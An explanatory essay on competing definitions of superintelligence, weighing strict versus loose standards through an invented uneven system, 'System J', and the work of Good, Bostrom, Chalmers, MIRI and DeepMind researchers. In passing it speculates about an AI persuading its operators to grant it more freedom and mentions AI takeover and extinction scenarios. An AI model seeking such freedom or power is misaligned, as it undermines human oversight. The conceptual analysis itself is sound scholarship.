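# What counts as superintelligence: superiority in nearly every cognitive domain, or great strengths with serious deficits

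## What is in dispute when people define superintelligence?

Superintelligence usually means an intellect that far surpasses human beings. Most people who use the word today mean some future form of artificial intelligence (AI), although *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), allows for other kinds, such as cultured brain tissue. The word now appears in proposed laws, forecasts and company names, but people disagree about how broad the superiority must be. Under a strict standard, a system counts only if it clearly exceeds humans in all, or virtually all, kinds of thinking. Under a looser standard, some vast strengths or a high overall score can be enough, even if the system does other things as badly as many people do, or worse. Merriam-Webster's definition of *superintelligence* covers both standards, describing an entity that surpasses humans "in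 overall intelligence or in some particular measure of intelligence".

### Intelligence, domains and profiles

Any definition of superintelligence depends on some idea of intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence*, the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) reviewed the definitions that psychologists had proposed and summarized them as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that perceives and acts. An environment is whatever it acts on, which may be as small as a coin-guessing game, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. The definition concerns only results, so a machine can count as intelligent without thinking the way people do. It also makes breadth part of intelligence, so an agent that excels in one environment but fails in the rest has little intelligence.

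Since environments are endless, people who measure ability sort tasks into domains, which are classes of cognitive tasks that they treat as one ability, such as mathematics or persuasion. Nobody has a definitive list. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, uses ten broad faculties: perception, generation (of speech, text and movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition. Evaluators would give a system tasks it has never seen, then give the same tasks under the same conditions to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. For each faculty, they would calculate the percentage of those people the system beats.

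A capability profile lists a system's performance level in each domain. A serious deficit is a domain in which the system performs no better than many ordinary humans. Burnell and colleagues set their own threshold at the median of the human sample, and they expect a system below it in even one faculty to struggle with some real-world work.

In 2023 Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed Levels of AGI, a grid that classifies systems by breadth and performance. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) gives the performance thresholds: a system is competent at a task if it outperforms more than half of people, expert above 90%, virtuoso above 99%, and superhuman if it outperforms everyone. The grid had only two levels of breadth, narrow for systems that handle one task or a small family of tasks, and general for those that handle many different kinds. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel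 objected to this and proposed five levels of generality, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents alongside the original scheme.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) ranks below superintelligence on most such scales. It roughly means AI at human level across most cognitive tasks, but definitions vary a lot. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Other definitions require superiority at most economically valuable work, or efficient learning of new skills. The policy researcher Helen Toner argues that these differences would hardly have mattered if AI had improved evenly, because one system would have met all the definitions at about the same time. But AI abilities turned out to be jagged, meaning very high in some domains and low in others, in a pattern unlike that of humans. A jagged system can meet one definition of AGI years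 before it meets another, and the same can happen with definitions of superintelligence.

### An invented case

An imaginary system, System J (for "jagged"), far surpasses the best living scientists in mathematics, programming and biology. It proves theorems that specialists had given up on and designs experiments that settle decades-old disputes in biology. But it is a poor judge of people. It rates obvious flatterers as trustworthy and misses the refusal in a polite reply. It is also bad at noticing its own mistakes, so it gives wrong answers as confidently as right ones.

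| Domain | Share of adults that System J outperforms | Compared with the best human specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | all | far ahead |
| Programming | all | far ahead |
| Biology | all | far ahead |
| Judging people | 40% | far behind |
| Noticing its own errors | 30% | far behind |

Is System J a superintelligence?

Some people would say System J is not superintelligent, because superiority has to be systematic. On this view, a superintelligence is an intellect that humans cannot expect to outdo anywhere that matters, and a reasonably shrewd adult can outdo System J by lying to it. The classic definitions mostly support this view. Bostrom did not count even the scientific community as a whole as a superintelligence, partly because it does much worse than a single human brain in many fields. The philosopher Susan Schneider has a separate term, "savant system", for a machine with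 System J's mix of strengths and deficits. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, share her doubts about ranking all minds on a single scale, but they note that many autistic people find the savant label deeply problematic, and they propose the term "strange intelligence" instead.

Others would say yes, because the strengths are enough. No human has ever matched System J in three fields that change the world a great deal, and every known intelligence has blind spots. Chilson and Schwitzgebel list some human ones: a very small working memory, slow arithmetic, the quick loss of facts once learned. If those gaps do not disqualify people from general intelligence, it is not obvious why two gaps should disqualify System J from something higher. (Chilson and Schwitzgebel do not themselves draw this conclusion. They would rather give up the ladder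 from narrow AI through AGI to superintelligence altogether.)

Another answer is that the choice is largely linguistic. The two camps agree about everything System J can and cannot do, but disagree about whether to call it a superintelligence. Legg and Hutter's *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) similarly concedes that it is hard to argue that one definition of intelligence is objectively correct, though some are more precise or more general than others. On this view, a speaker's further claims about the system are what matter. System J could plausibly speed up the design of its successors, since that work draws on mathematics and programming. It is much less clear whether it could persuade its operators to give it more freedom, because it reads people so badly. Calling it a superintelligence settles neither question. Toner similarly asks people who expect a sudden change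 to name the milestone they have in mind, such as fully automated AI research.

### Four choices in every definition

Disagreement about System J can have several sources at once, because a definition of superintelligence has to specify which domains count, which humans the system must beat, by what margin, and how many exceptions to allow. System J qualifies if a superintelligence is defined as a system far ahead of the best individual expert in every domain of scientific research, and those domains are mathematics, programming and biology. This definition is a starting point for examining the effect of each choice.

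System J fails if the domains are widened to include social skills, which Bostrom names alongside scientific creativity and general wisdom, because its social skills are poor. The result also depends on how finely the domains are divided. The chess program Stockfish beats every grandmaster, so it passes easily if chess is one domain. But *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes a locked position in which White has extra pieces that can achieve nothing. A human player sees the draw at once, whereas Stockfish rates White as winning until someone plays the moves out. If assessing locked positions counts as a separate domain, Stockfish has a deficit within chess even though it is the strongest player in the world.

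Definitions of superintelligence differ in their comparison class, meaning the humans a system must outperform. Suppose System J outdoes any single biologist, but a drug company with ten thousand researchers still makes more discoveries in a year than it does. System J then meets a standard set by the best individual expert but not one set by a large organisation. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes artificial superintelligence as more capable than large organisations of humans, and *Keep the Future Human* (2023) refers to intellectual feats beyond any human or collection of humans. A lower standard is also hard to test, because, as Burnell and colleagues note, no realistic sample of adults will capture the full range of human ability. A system that outperforms everyone in the sample may still do worse than the best biologist alive, who was probably not in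 it.

The margin is how far above the comparison class the system must be. An earlier version of System J might have beaten the best human expert in each of the three sciences, but only in 55 contests out of 100. It would satisfy a definition that requires better performance than the best human's, but not one that requires far better performance. Older definitions tend to require the large margin. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 of machines that "far surpass" human intellectual activity, in a passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote. Some tasks leave no room for a large margin, and a sensible definition has to allow for them. Perfect play at noughts and crosses ends in a draw, for example, so no intellect can play much better than a careful child.

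One dispute is over how many exceptions a definition allows. Suppose evaluators test System J in twenty domains and find it far ahead of the best experts in eighteen, with its two known weaknesses as the only exceptions. It fails a definition that requires superiority in all domains and meets one that requires it in most. Whether it meets one that requires superiority in "virtually all" domains is unclear, because nobody has said whether 90% is enough. Toner reports a complaint from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra that people interpret such phrases in massively different ways.

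A definition that allows no exceptions has already determined the result in a real case, though the case was about AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) considers AI systems that a 2025 study had measured against a well-educated adult. The systems did well in domains that depend on knowledge but had critical deficits elsewhere, prominently in storing long-term memories. They did not qualify as AGI because the definition required parity in every domain, and no amount of extra knowledge could have made up for the deficits.

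How evaluators divide cognition into domains affects how many exceptions they count. If they split the judging of people into detecting lies, reading moods and predicting quarrels, System J may go from two exceptions to four without any change in what it can do. If they fold the same tasks into one large domain called reasoning, its strength in mathematics may hide the weakness entirely. A count of domains is therefore worth little until someone has justified the list. The same goes for a single overall score, which in effect lets strengths offset weaknesses at a rate its designer picks.

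### Why a calculator does not count

Hardly anyone calls a pocket calculator a superintelligence, even though it beats every human at arithmetic. AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon* points out that a calculator would qualify if the word meant simply exceeding human intelligence at something, and that a drug-sniffing dog arguably would too. According to Wilks (2019), Bostrom's definition mentions many domains because machines have long outperformed people in narrow ones, from arithmetic to chess.

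The chess case shows that requiring breadth does more than exclude calculators. Legg and Hutter compare Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. If the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it. Their formal measure of intelligence also favors breadth. It adds up the reward an agent can expect in every computable environment, weighting each environment by 2<sup>−K</sup>, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, so each additional bit halves the weight. Deep Blue earns a high reward in one environment, which has a tiny weight because it is fairly complex, and earns little in any other. A very simple program that keeps a table of which action earned a reward after which observation scores higher, because it can exploit elementary regularities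 in almost every environment.

Common classifications also separate narrow superiority from superintelligence. A table in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), adapted from Levels of AGI, classifies calculator software as narrow technology that is not AI, and Stockfish and the game-playing program AlphaZero as superhuman narrow AI. It reserves the label "artificial superintelligence" for superhuman performance with general scope. One exception is *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?*, which calls chess programs "superintelligent narrow AIs", although the word "narrow" indicates their limited scope.

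System J is a harder case than Deep Blue because it leads in mathematics, programming and biology, which are large and varied fields, so it is not narrow in the way a chess computer is. The calculator example therefore rules out only the loosest definition of superintelligence, on which any single superhuman skill is enough. Anyone who wants to call System J a superintelligence still has to say how much breadth is enough, and there may be no principled threshold. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think there is no sharp break between narrow and general intelligence, since every intelligence they know of, including human intelligence, is narrow in some respects and general to some degree.

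## What does the strict standard require?

Writers have defined the strict standard in many ways since 1965. Some require only that a system outperform the best individual, while others require that it far outperform whole organisations, so a system could meet one strict definition and fail another.

### Good and Bostrom

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The word "all" leaves no room for exceptions. The comparison class consists of individuals, but it is still demanding, since "any man however clever" takes in the best chess player when the activity is chess and the best diplomat when it is diplomacy. The machine has to beat every specialist at the specialist's own subject. Good does not mention groups, so his machine need not outperform a large organisation. (His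 forecast of an intelligence explosion relies on just one of these activities, the design of machines.)

In 1998 Bostrom relaxed the wording slightly, asking for an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in "practically every field". "Practically" allows a few exceptions, but probably not scientific creativity, general wisdom or social skills, which he lists by name. System J has plenty of scientific creativity but lacks social skills, and it probably lacks general wisdom too, because it cannot tell when it is wrong.

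The best evidence that Bostrom meant deficits to disqualify is his exclusion of companies and the scientific community. Besides their poor performance in many fields, he objects that they are not intellects. That objection would have been enough to rule them out, so the case does not prove that deficits alone disqualify. But the complaint about performance only makes sense if great strengths cannot pay for ordinary weaknesses. And the weakness he picks as an example really is ordinary: nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community", though any talkative adult can hold one. (Bostrom's later work does recognise a collective form of superintelligence.)

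Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives his better-known definition, an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest". It compares the system with "humans" rather than the best human brains, which is vaguer. Read very literally, it might admit a system far above the average person, though I. J. Good's definition had ruled this out decades earlier with the words "however clever". The phrase "of interest" is also new. It excludes domains that nobody cares about, but doesn't specify whose interest counts.

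### How large a lead

"Far surpass", "much smarter" and "greatly exceeds" all require a large margin but don't specify its size. The philosopher David Chalmers gives a rough size in *The Singularity* (2010). He uses "AI" for artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence. An AI++ system is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

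If *m* is a measure of intelligence, the requirement is:

*m*(AI++) − *m*(best human) ≥ *m*(best human) − *m*(mouse)

If the mouse scores 1 and the best human scores 100, the threshold for superintelligence is 199, which is as far above the human as the human is above the mouse. On a logarithmic scale, the mouse scores 0 and the human scores 2, so the threshold is 4, which corresponds to 10,000 on the original scale. Both scales rank every mind in the same order, but their thresholds differ by a factor of about fifty. The comparison with a mouse shows that the gap is meant to be huge, but it doesn't set a specific margin unless someone justifies a choice of scale.

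Chalmers's definition also has no list of domains. He assumes, for simplicity, that some measure assigns an intelligence value to any system, and he acknowledges that a critic might deny that any single property deserves the name "intelligence". When each system has only one number, poor social judgement can do no more than lower the total. System J might even qualify as AI++ if the measure gave enough weight to mathematics. So Chalmers is about as strict as anyone on the margin, but his definition does not settle how much unevenness to allow. (Even his own comparison has exceptions: a mouse can pick out scents that people miss.)

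Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, uses a similar image but specifies the domains. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he said there was no one standard definition and offered his own, an AI that is better than any human at every cognitive task, and likely better than all humans combined. He thinks that picturing an Einstein for every subject understates the gap, which he says is closer to the one between an average human and a mouse or an ant.

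### Tasks with a ceiling

Read literally, Good's definition is impossible to satisfy if noughts and crosses, with its ceiling of perfect play, counts as an intellectual activity. Arbital's *Superintelligent*, an entry from a website that explained concepts in AI safety, avoids this by grading a machine's performance in each domain:

- Subhuman: worse than most humans.
- Par-human: about as good as most humans, better in some places and worse in others.
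- Weakly superhuman: better than all humans most of the time, and better than most humans all of the time.
- Strongly superhuman: better than all humans by a significant margin.
- Optimal: impossible to do better.

A superintelligence has to be strongly superhuman, or at least optimal, in every cognitive domain. Always drawing at noughts and crosses would not disqualify it, because optimal play guarantees only a draw. The earlier version of System J, with 55 wins in 100, would be only weakly superhuman, so it would fall short even in its best subjects.

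Whether a task has a ceiling depends on how one describes it. The abstract game of noughts and crosses has one, but Arbital points out that in an actual game, a player who badly wants to win can sabotage the opponent. A superintelligence would therefore have an advantage in the actual game.

Another way to deal with ceilings is to require a large lead only where there is room to improve on human performance. This is weaker than Arbital's rule. It exempts noughts and crosses, so a machine that lost every game could still qualify, whereas Arbital's rule requires perfect play. The "room to improve" version therefore needs a further condition that the system at least match humans where no room is left.

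Neither version deals well with tasks that people do almost perfectly. Suppose the best scholar scores 98 out of 100 on an exam, and a significant margin means ten marks. A system that scores 99 is neither ten marks ahead nor optimal, so it fails Arbital's test. One fix would be to require the system to close a fixed share of the gap between the best human score and the ceiling. If *h* is the best human score, *c* the ceiling and *k* the required share, the system must score at least *h* + *k*(*c* − *h*). With *k* at one half, 99 is enough. Where humans are already at the ceiling, the system must get a perfect score, as it must under Arbital's test.

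There is also a limit to how well anyone can forecast with given information. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, from the website for AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divides intelligence into predicting what will happen and steering events towards a goal. Yudkowsky and Soares would score a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. For a fair coin, a forecaster who gives heads a probability of *q* expects a score of ½ log *q* + ½ log(1 − *q*), which is highest when *q* is one half. A schoolchild can give that answer, and a superintelligence could improve on it only with more information, such as measurements of the coin's motion as it leaves the thumb.

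In most domains that matter, the ceiling is unknown. Nobody has worked out perfect play in chess, and perfect persuasion is not well defined. An evaluator could rarely certify that a performance is optimal, so the ceiling rule would excuse few real weaknesses.

Arbital also infers from its definition that people should not be able to predict a superintelligence's mistakes, which gives a more practical test. A superintelligence may not know exactly how many hydrogen atoms the Sun contains, but people should not be able to predict that its guess will be 10% too low because hydrogen atoms are light, since it would already have allowed for that. Arbital considers such a prediction at least as implausible as predicting, without private information, that Microsoft's share price will rise 20% in six months.

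The strict standard also applies to plans. Suppose someone claims that a superintelligence with goals *U* will follow plan π₀, and a human thinks of another plan, π₁, that would achieve more of *U* on average (E[*U* | π₁] > E[*U* | π₀]). Arbital treats this as a refutation of the claim by default. The superintelligence very probably won't choose π₀, though it might not choose π₁ either, since a still better plan may exist.

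This test needs no list of domains, because one predictable mistake is enough to fail it. System J fails if a colleague can predict that it will trust a flatterer. Stockfish fails even within chess, since human players can predict that it will misjudge locked positions. The obvious weakness of the test is that humans have to recognise the better answer, so a system could pass while making mistakes that no human would ever notice.

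### Domains that matter in practice

Yudkowsky and Soares require superiority only in domains that matter in practice. *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), another page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, distinguishes "superhuman" from "superintelligent" AI. A superhuman AI has whatever general ability separates humans from chimpanzees, and is clearly better overall than the smartest individuals at solving problems and working out what is true, though top humans may still beat it at a few tasks. A superintelligent AI is so far ahead that neither individuals nor real-world groups can compete with it at all in "any practically important domain".

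Under this definition, a single important weakness disqualifies an AI from being superintelligent, but an unimportant one does not. A superintelligent AI could be mediocre at composing limericks, for example, if little depends on them. Judging people is clearly important in practice, so System J is not superintelligent on this definition. It might not be superhuman either, because it would have to outperform the best humans across a wide range of difficult tasks, and it is far worse than they are in two of its five domains.

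Yudkowsky and Soares call their definitions "very rough", and in the book they use the two terms they define mostly interchangeably. They distinguish the terms for a story about an AI takeover in which the machines start out only slightly smarter than humans. They think an AI could cause human extinction without being superintelligent in their sense. Arbital makes a similar point about research, warning that many AI safety problems should appear before full superintelligence does. So people can use the strict definition without believing that only systems meeting it would be dangerous.

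Yudkowsky and Soares divide intelligence into prediction and steering, which helps in deciding what counts as a deficit. They point out that opposing generals may be equally skilled although they want opposite outcomes. As minds with the same information improve, their predictions tend to agree, but they can steer toward any outcome. An AI that writes rude letters may know exactly how readers will react and not care, so the letters don't prove that it is bad at manners. But System J wrongly predicts that flatterers will prove honest, and that is a deficit whatever its goals are.

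MIRI's *The Problem* defines artificial superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans "in all capacities", including economic, scientific and military ones, with no restriction to important domains. Economic and military capacities are odd things to include in a definition of intelligence, because they depend on factories, money and allies as well as thought. MIRI's researchers may mean the ability to plan in these areas, or they may expect a superintelligence to acquire the resources.

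MIRI's researchers expect weak AIs to have a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills, and strong AIs to fall well outside the human range. They would therefore place System J's uneven profile at an early stage, before superintelligence. But this prediction is separate from MIRI's definition. If AI systems stayed uneven forever, none would ever count as a superintelligence under that definition, however much they could do.

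### Beating organisations

*From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, uses the strictest comparison class. It defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a general intelligence that exceeds large groups of human experts in virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. It defines artificial general intelligence, by contrast, as roughly median human performance on most cognitive tasks. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and the Go program AlphaGo don't qualify as ASI because each is superhuman in only one domain.

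The standard compares an AI with groups of people partly because one AI may run as millions of copies at once, which makes it hard to say whether it should be compared with one person or many. The groups are hypothetical, well coordinated and recruited from the whole human population. The AI has to beat the best result such a group could get, whether from a team of the ideal size or from one gifted member. This is more demanding than Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with "real-world groups", which include badly run ones.

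To make the bar more concrete, Genewein and colleagues describe tens of thousands of experts who work together on a single problem for ten years, using the technology and knowledge available in 2010. An ASI must reliably beat them in a tenth of the time or less. With 20,000 experts, it would need to outdo 200,000 person-years of work within a year. This standard includes speed, so Chalmers would not count all of it as intelligence. He treats the two as separate, and running the same mind faster does not, on his view, make it more intelligent.

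The standard specifies the year 2010 because people become more capable as their tools improve. With no limit on tools, they could match an ASI at any task by first building one and then asking it for the answer, so no machine could ever surpass them. The 2010 starting point is meant to rule this out, on the assumption that ten years from then would not be long enough to build an ASI.

Genewein and colleagues also considered a "human obsolescence" definition, under which a system is an ASI if it performs virtually the same alone as it does with a large group of humans helping. They rejected it for their report because it sets a higher bar, possibly much higher, since humans might continue to add something useful to very powerful systems. They also thought it invited a misunderstanding, because humans would be far from obsolete even if they could add no useful thinking to an ASI's work. Someone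 would still have to use the system to produce things that humans find worthwhile.

The rejected definition has the advantage of detecting deficits directly. If System J works with someone who is good at spotting liars, the pair will do better than System J alone, so System J fails. Nobody has to list the domains of cognition, because any gap a human can fill shows up as an improvement. But the test measures both how good the machine is and how well it works with people. A flawed system that ignored all advice might do no better with help, and would then pass.

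Genewein and colleagues add that a system at human-expert level across a broad set of tasks, but no higher, would arguably also be a form of superintelligence, between their AGI and their ASI. Such a system is almost the reverse of System J, because it would have no serious deficits but would not beat the best specialists in any domain. Its breadth would still exceed any human's, since no one has ever been an expert in medicine, law, engineering and diplomacy all at once. It would fail Bostrom's 1998 definition because it is not much smarter than the best human brains in any field. Genewein and colleagues seem to accept that breadth can make up for not outperforming specialists, but they do not suggest that far outperforming specialists in some domains could make up for a lack of breadth.

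Morris and colleagues set a lower bar for the top level of their Levels of AGI, which requires a general system that outperforms every human. Genewein and colleagues describe their own definition as similar to this level, but they compare the system with large groups of experts instead of individual experts. The top level also requires no particular margin, so a system could qualify by beating the best human only slightly. The number of deficits it allows is less clear. Genewein and colleagues gloss a lower level, "Competent AGI", as median performance on *most* cognitive tasks. If "most" also applies at the top level, a system could reach it despite being weak in several domains.

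Some researchers would also require superintelligence to be open-ended, meaning that it keeps generating outputs that a human observer would find new. *What is AI superintelligence?*, an explainer from Australia's ADM+S Centre that draws on Morris's levels, describes this proposal. Percentiles don't measure open-endedness, so a system could beat everyone on every existing test and still fail this requirement if it stopped producing anything new after a year.

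### How many exceptions "virtually all" allows

| Definition | Domains | Humans to beat | Margin | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good (1965) | all intellectual activities | any individual | far ahead | none |
| Bostrom (1998) | fields of thought, including social skills | the best brains | much smarter | a few |
| *Superintelligence* (2014) | domains of interest | humans | great | a few |
| Chalmers | one overall measure | the most intelligent person | like human over mouse | not addressed |
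| Arbital | all cognitive domains | all humans | significant, unless optimal | none |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | practically important ones | individuals and real groups | too large for competition | unimportant domains only |
| MIRI | all capacities | humans | substantial | none |
| Genewein and colleagues | tasks of human interest and activity | large expert groups | reliably better, ten times faster | a few |

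Bostrom's exclusion of the scientific community gives little guidance on how many fields a superintelligence can do badly in. He says that the community does badly in *many* fields, which leaves open whether he would also exclude a system that does badly in only one.

"Virtually all" can refer to the number of domains or to their importance, and the two readings differ when a single exception matters a great deal. Suppose a system beats every human in 19 domains out of 20 but cannot learn anything after its training ends. Its 95% might well be "virtually all" by count, but surely not by importance, since the system would fall further behind with every discovery that others made. If its one weakness were sight-reading music instead, the count would be the same, but hardly anyone would consider the exception important.

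The count is also arbitrary, since it changes when someone divides a domain in two. The logarithmic score that Yudkowsky and Soares recommend for forecasts gives the same total whether a forecaster treats the color of the sky and the wetness of the ground as one question or two, because the probabilities multiply and so their logarithms add. Nothing comparable exists for domains of intelligence, which makes the importance reading more sensible. But that reading requires judging what is worth doing, and people disagree about that.

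In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) say that definitions of AGI conceal political or ethical assumptions, and they object when researchers present goals that rest on such assumptions as purely technical. They think that disagreements about these assumptions also affect the word "superintelligence". Their complaint applies to the phrase "domains of interest". A company may be most interested in making money and an army in winning wars, while a hospital patient may care a great deal whether the system can comfort someone. A system could be superior in virtually all the domains that interest the company but in few of those that interest the patient.

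Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also list eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning and note that most papers never define the term. A system may be general because it performs many predefined tasks, for example, or because it copes with data unlike anything in its training. System J might do virtually all familiar kinds of laboratory work brilliantly but fail when the equipment changes. Whether it is then superior in virtually all laboratory tasks depends on which meaning of generality applies.

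The definitions from I. J. Good ("all") and Arbital ("every") allow no exceptions. This avoids these arguments, but it makes a system's status depend on its worst domain, however trivial. Yudkowsky and Soares's restriction to practically important domains seems the better compromise. Applying it still takes judgement, but it excludes a system with a serious weakness without disqualifying one for writing poor limericks.

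### Whether a superintelligence must be conscious

The philosopher David Pearce sets a stricter standard than any of these writers. His "full-spectrum" superintelligence would have to understand and explore conscious experience as well as solve problems. On Pearce's view, a machine that outperformed every organisation on Earth at every task but felt nothing would still have a very large deficit, because it would have no first-hand knowledge of pain, colour or joy.

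The usual objection is that this makes consciousness part of the definition. Bostrom deliberately left open whether a superintelligence has subjective experiences. Chalmers sets consciousness aside in his argument by measuring intelligence wholly in terms of behavior. His reason is that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

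A defender of Pearce could answer that experience is itself a source of knowledge, so a mind without it is ignorant of something real. That may be true, but if this ignorance limits what the system can do, perhaps in comforting the bereaved or predicting what frightened people will do, the other strict definitions should already count the resulting poor performance as a deficit. If the ignorance doesn't affect performance, no test could detect it, and evaluators would have to settle whether a machine was conscious before they could tell whether it was a superintelligence.

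## What do the looser standards allow?

Some people who reject the strict standard call a system superintelligent if it is far ahead of humans in a single domain. Others accept great speed, the combined work of many ordinary minds, or superiority in whatever matters in practice. Susan Schneider keeps the strict meaning of "superintelligence" but adds a broader category that includes it. These looser standards allow different weaknesses, so System J meets some of the standards and fails others.

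### Superiority in one or a few domains

A system counts as a "narrow" or "domain-specific" superintelligence if it far outperforms humans in a limited field, even if it is useless at everything else. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, credit the idea to Bostrom's 2014 book. Their examples are the chess computer Deep Blue and AlphaZero, which mastered Go and shogi as well as chess.

Erler and Müller find the idea useful because they write about using AI to improve human thinking, and they doubt that full superintelligence will arrive soon. They discuss a moral adviser proposed by the philosophers Giubilini and Savulescu. It would work out what a person's stated values imply, using more information than any human expert could handle. It would be superhuman at moral reasoning without having to be an AGI. Erler and Müller think that if engineers could build it, they could probably also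 build advisers on money, careers and health, and people might then have to balance the advice of several narrow superintelligences.

The example also shows that a skill called "narrow" may require broad knowledge. Chess has fixed rules, but advice on whether to report a colleague for theft may depend on employment law, the colleague's character and how the rest of the office will react. A machine that gave better advice than any human expert would have to know a great deal besides ethics. System J could not give such advice because it would believe the colleague's excuses.

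The engineer Eric Drexler separates great ability from universal ability for a different reason. In EA Global's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he describes future AI as a range of products that provide different services, and wants to discuss superintelligent systems that are not agents. He thinks definitions like I. J. Good's and Bostrom's confuse general learning with universal competence. A child can learn any language on Earth but usually speaks only one or two. Similarly, a machine that could master any profession in a week might be incompetent at most of them today.

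System J passes the narrow test three times over, but a pocket calculator passes it too.

Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, objects to the phrase "narrow superintelligence". Under that usage, Bostrom's concept becomes "general superintelligence", and "superintelligence" alone covers narrow systems too. Sotos finds this wordy and says it "corrupts" the definition he takes from Good and Bostrom. He prefers "savant" for any computing system that greatly exceeds humans in only one or a few domains, from a calculator to a program that predicts how proteins fold. The separate word matters to him because he argues that savants are the more urgent danger, which would be hard to explain if both kinds of system had the same name.

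His objection is stronger against the word alone than against the phrase with its adjective. A toy gun is not a gun, but nobody is confused as long as people keep saying "toy". People get confused when someone drops the adjective, as headline writers and advertisers tend to do. If Erler and Müller read Bostrom correctly, Bostrom himself helped start the usage that Sotos says corrupts his definition.

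Sotos's terms don't cover systems that fall between a savant and a superintelligence. In his charts of 20 domains, the superintelligence exceeds human performance in 17 and the savant in two. A system far ahead in ten would be neither, because ten is more than "a few" and much less than "virtually all". System J is hard to place because it leads in three domains out of five. If the list grew to 20 and System J were ordinary in all the new domains, it would clearly be a savant.

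### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom's 2014 book distinguishes speed, collective and quality superintelligence. *Speed superintelligence*, an Effective Altruism Forum entry by Pablo, describes the speed form as a system that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance far exceeds that of any current system. A quality superintelligence thinks better, but not necessarily faster.

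Speed can compensate for many weaknesses. Bostrom notes elsewhere that an artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one. A whole mind running at that rate would get through a year of thinking in about 32 seconds, and could read every relevant paper before a human expert had started the first. But the mind in Pablo's definition is a typical one, so it might have a serious deficit in any domain where more time does not help. Someone who cannot tell when a friend is upset may still be unable to after a year of thought. A fast mind would also have to wait for physical processes, such as the growth of cell cultures.

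Collective superintelligence does well on tasks that people can split up and work on in parallel, but badly on other tasks. *Superintelligence 5*, which the researcher Katja Grace wrote in 2014 for a reading group on Bostrom's book, uses the example of finding a fact online. A person who worked ten times faster would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one person would.

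The quality form may tolerate the most unevenness, though summaries of it differ. According to Grace, a quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans cannot do in practice, "without necessarily being better or faster at the things humans can do". System J qualifies on this reading because it proves theorems that specialists had given up on, and its poor judgement of people does not disqualify it. Pablo and Leo's *Quality superintelligence* requires a system to be at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. Under that definition, System J's status depends on whether "more intelligent" refers to its best work or to all of it.

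The other two forms don't help System J. It would trust the same flatterers sooner if its designers ran it a million times faster, and so would every copy if they ran a thousand and let them vote. Grace observes that groups of people often do better than individuals because their members have different knowledge and approaches, but identical copies lack this variety.

Bostrom can accept such gaps because he doesn't expect them to last. He thinks the three forms differ in "direct reach", meaning the tasks each can do immediately, but have the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually develop the technology to create the others. Wilks finds this odd. He points out that computers have become enormously faster, but he credits the improvement in AI to better theories and algorithms and to larger capacity. This is a good argument against expecting speed alone to produce quality. It is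 weaker against Bostrom, who is talking about a fast mind that can do research and so might produce better theories. Whether it would do so depends on whether the typical mind it was modelled on could do AI research.

### Companies, religions and other collectives

Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence excluded companies, but his later category of collective superintelligence might seem to include them. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* lists reasons why organised groups outperform individuals at cognitive tasks. For example, a large accounting firm can complete more audits than one accountant, and teaching people a method usually takes less effort than letting them discover it themselves.

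However, no existing company can meet Bostrom's threshold for collective superintelligence, which requires vastly outperforming any current collective intelligence across many very general domains. An existing company is itself a current collective intelligence, so it would have to vastly outperform itself. Bostrom uses the early twenty-first century as the baseline, and he allows that humanity's present collective intelligence might approach superintelligence by Pleistocene standards.

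Bostrom's reason for excluding companies has changed since 1998, when the scientific community failed to qualify partly because it was uneven. Under the collective definition, today's organisations fail to qualify because they are not powerful enough. A future organisation would need to excel only in "many" very general domains, so it could presumably qualify even if nobody could hold a conversation with it.

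In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, one participant found it strange to set different thresholds for different kinds of system, because if something special happens when an AI reaches a certain level of intelligence, something similar should happen when an organisation does. Another replied that Bostrom is mainly interested in a machine that nobody could rival. Walmart and South Korea may be more capable than any living person, but neither is likely to become invincible or to improve itself explosively. If that is right, Bostrom's real concern is the balance of power, and "superintelligence" is a rough way of referring to it.

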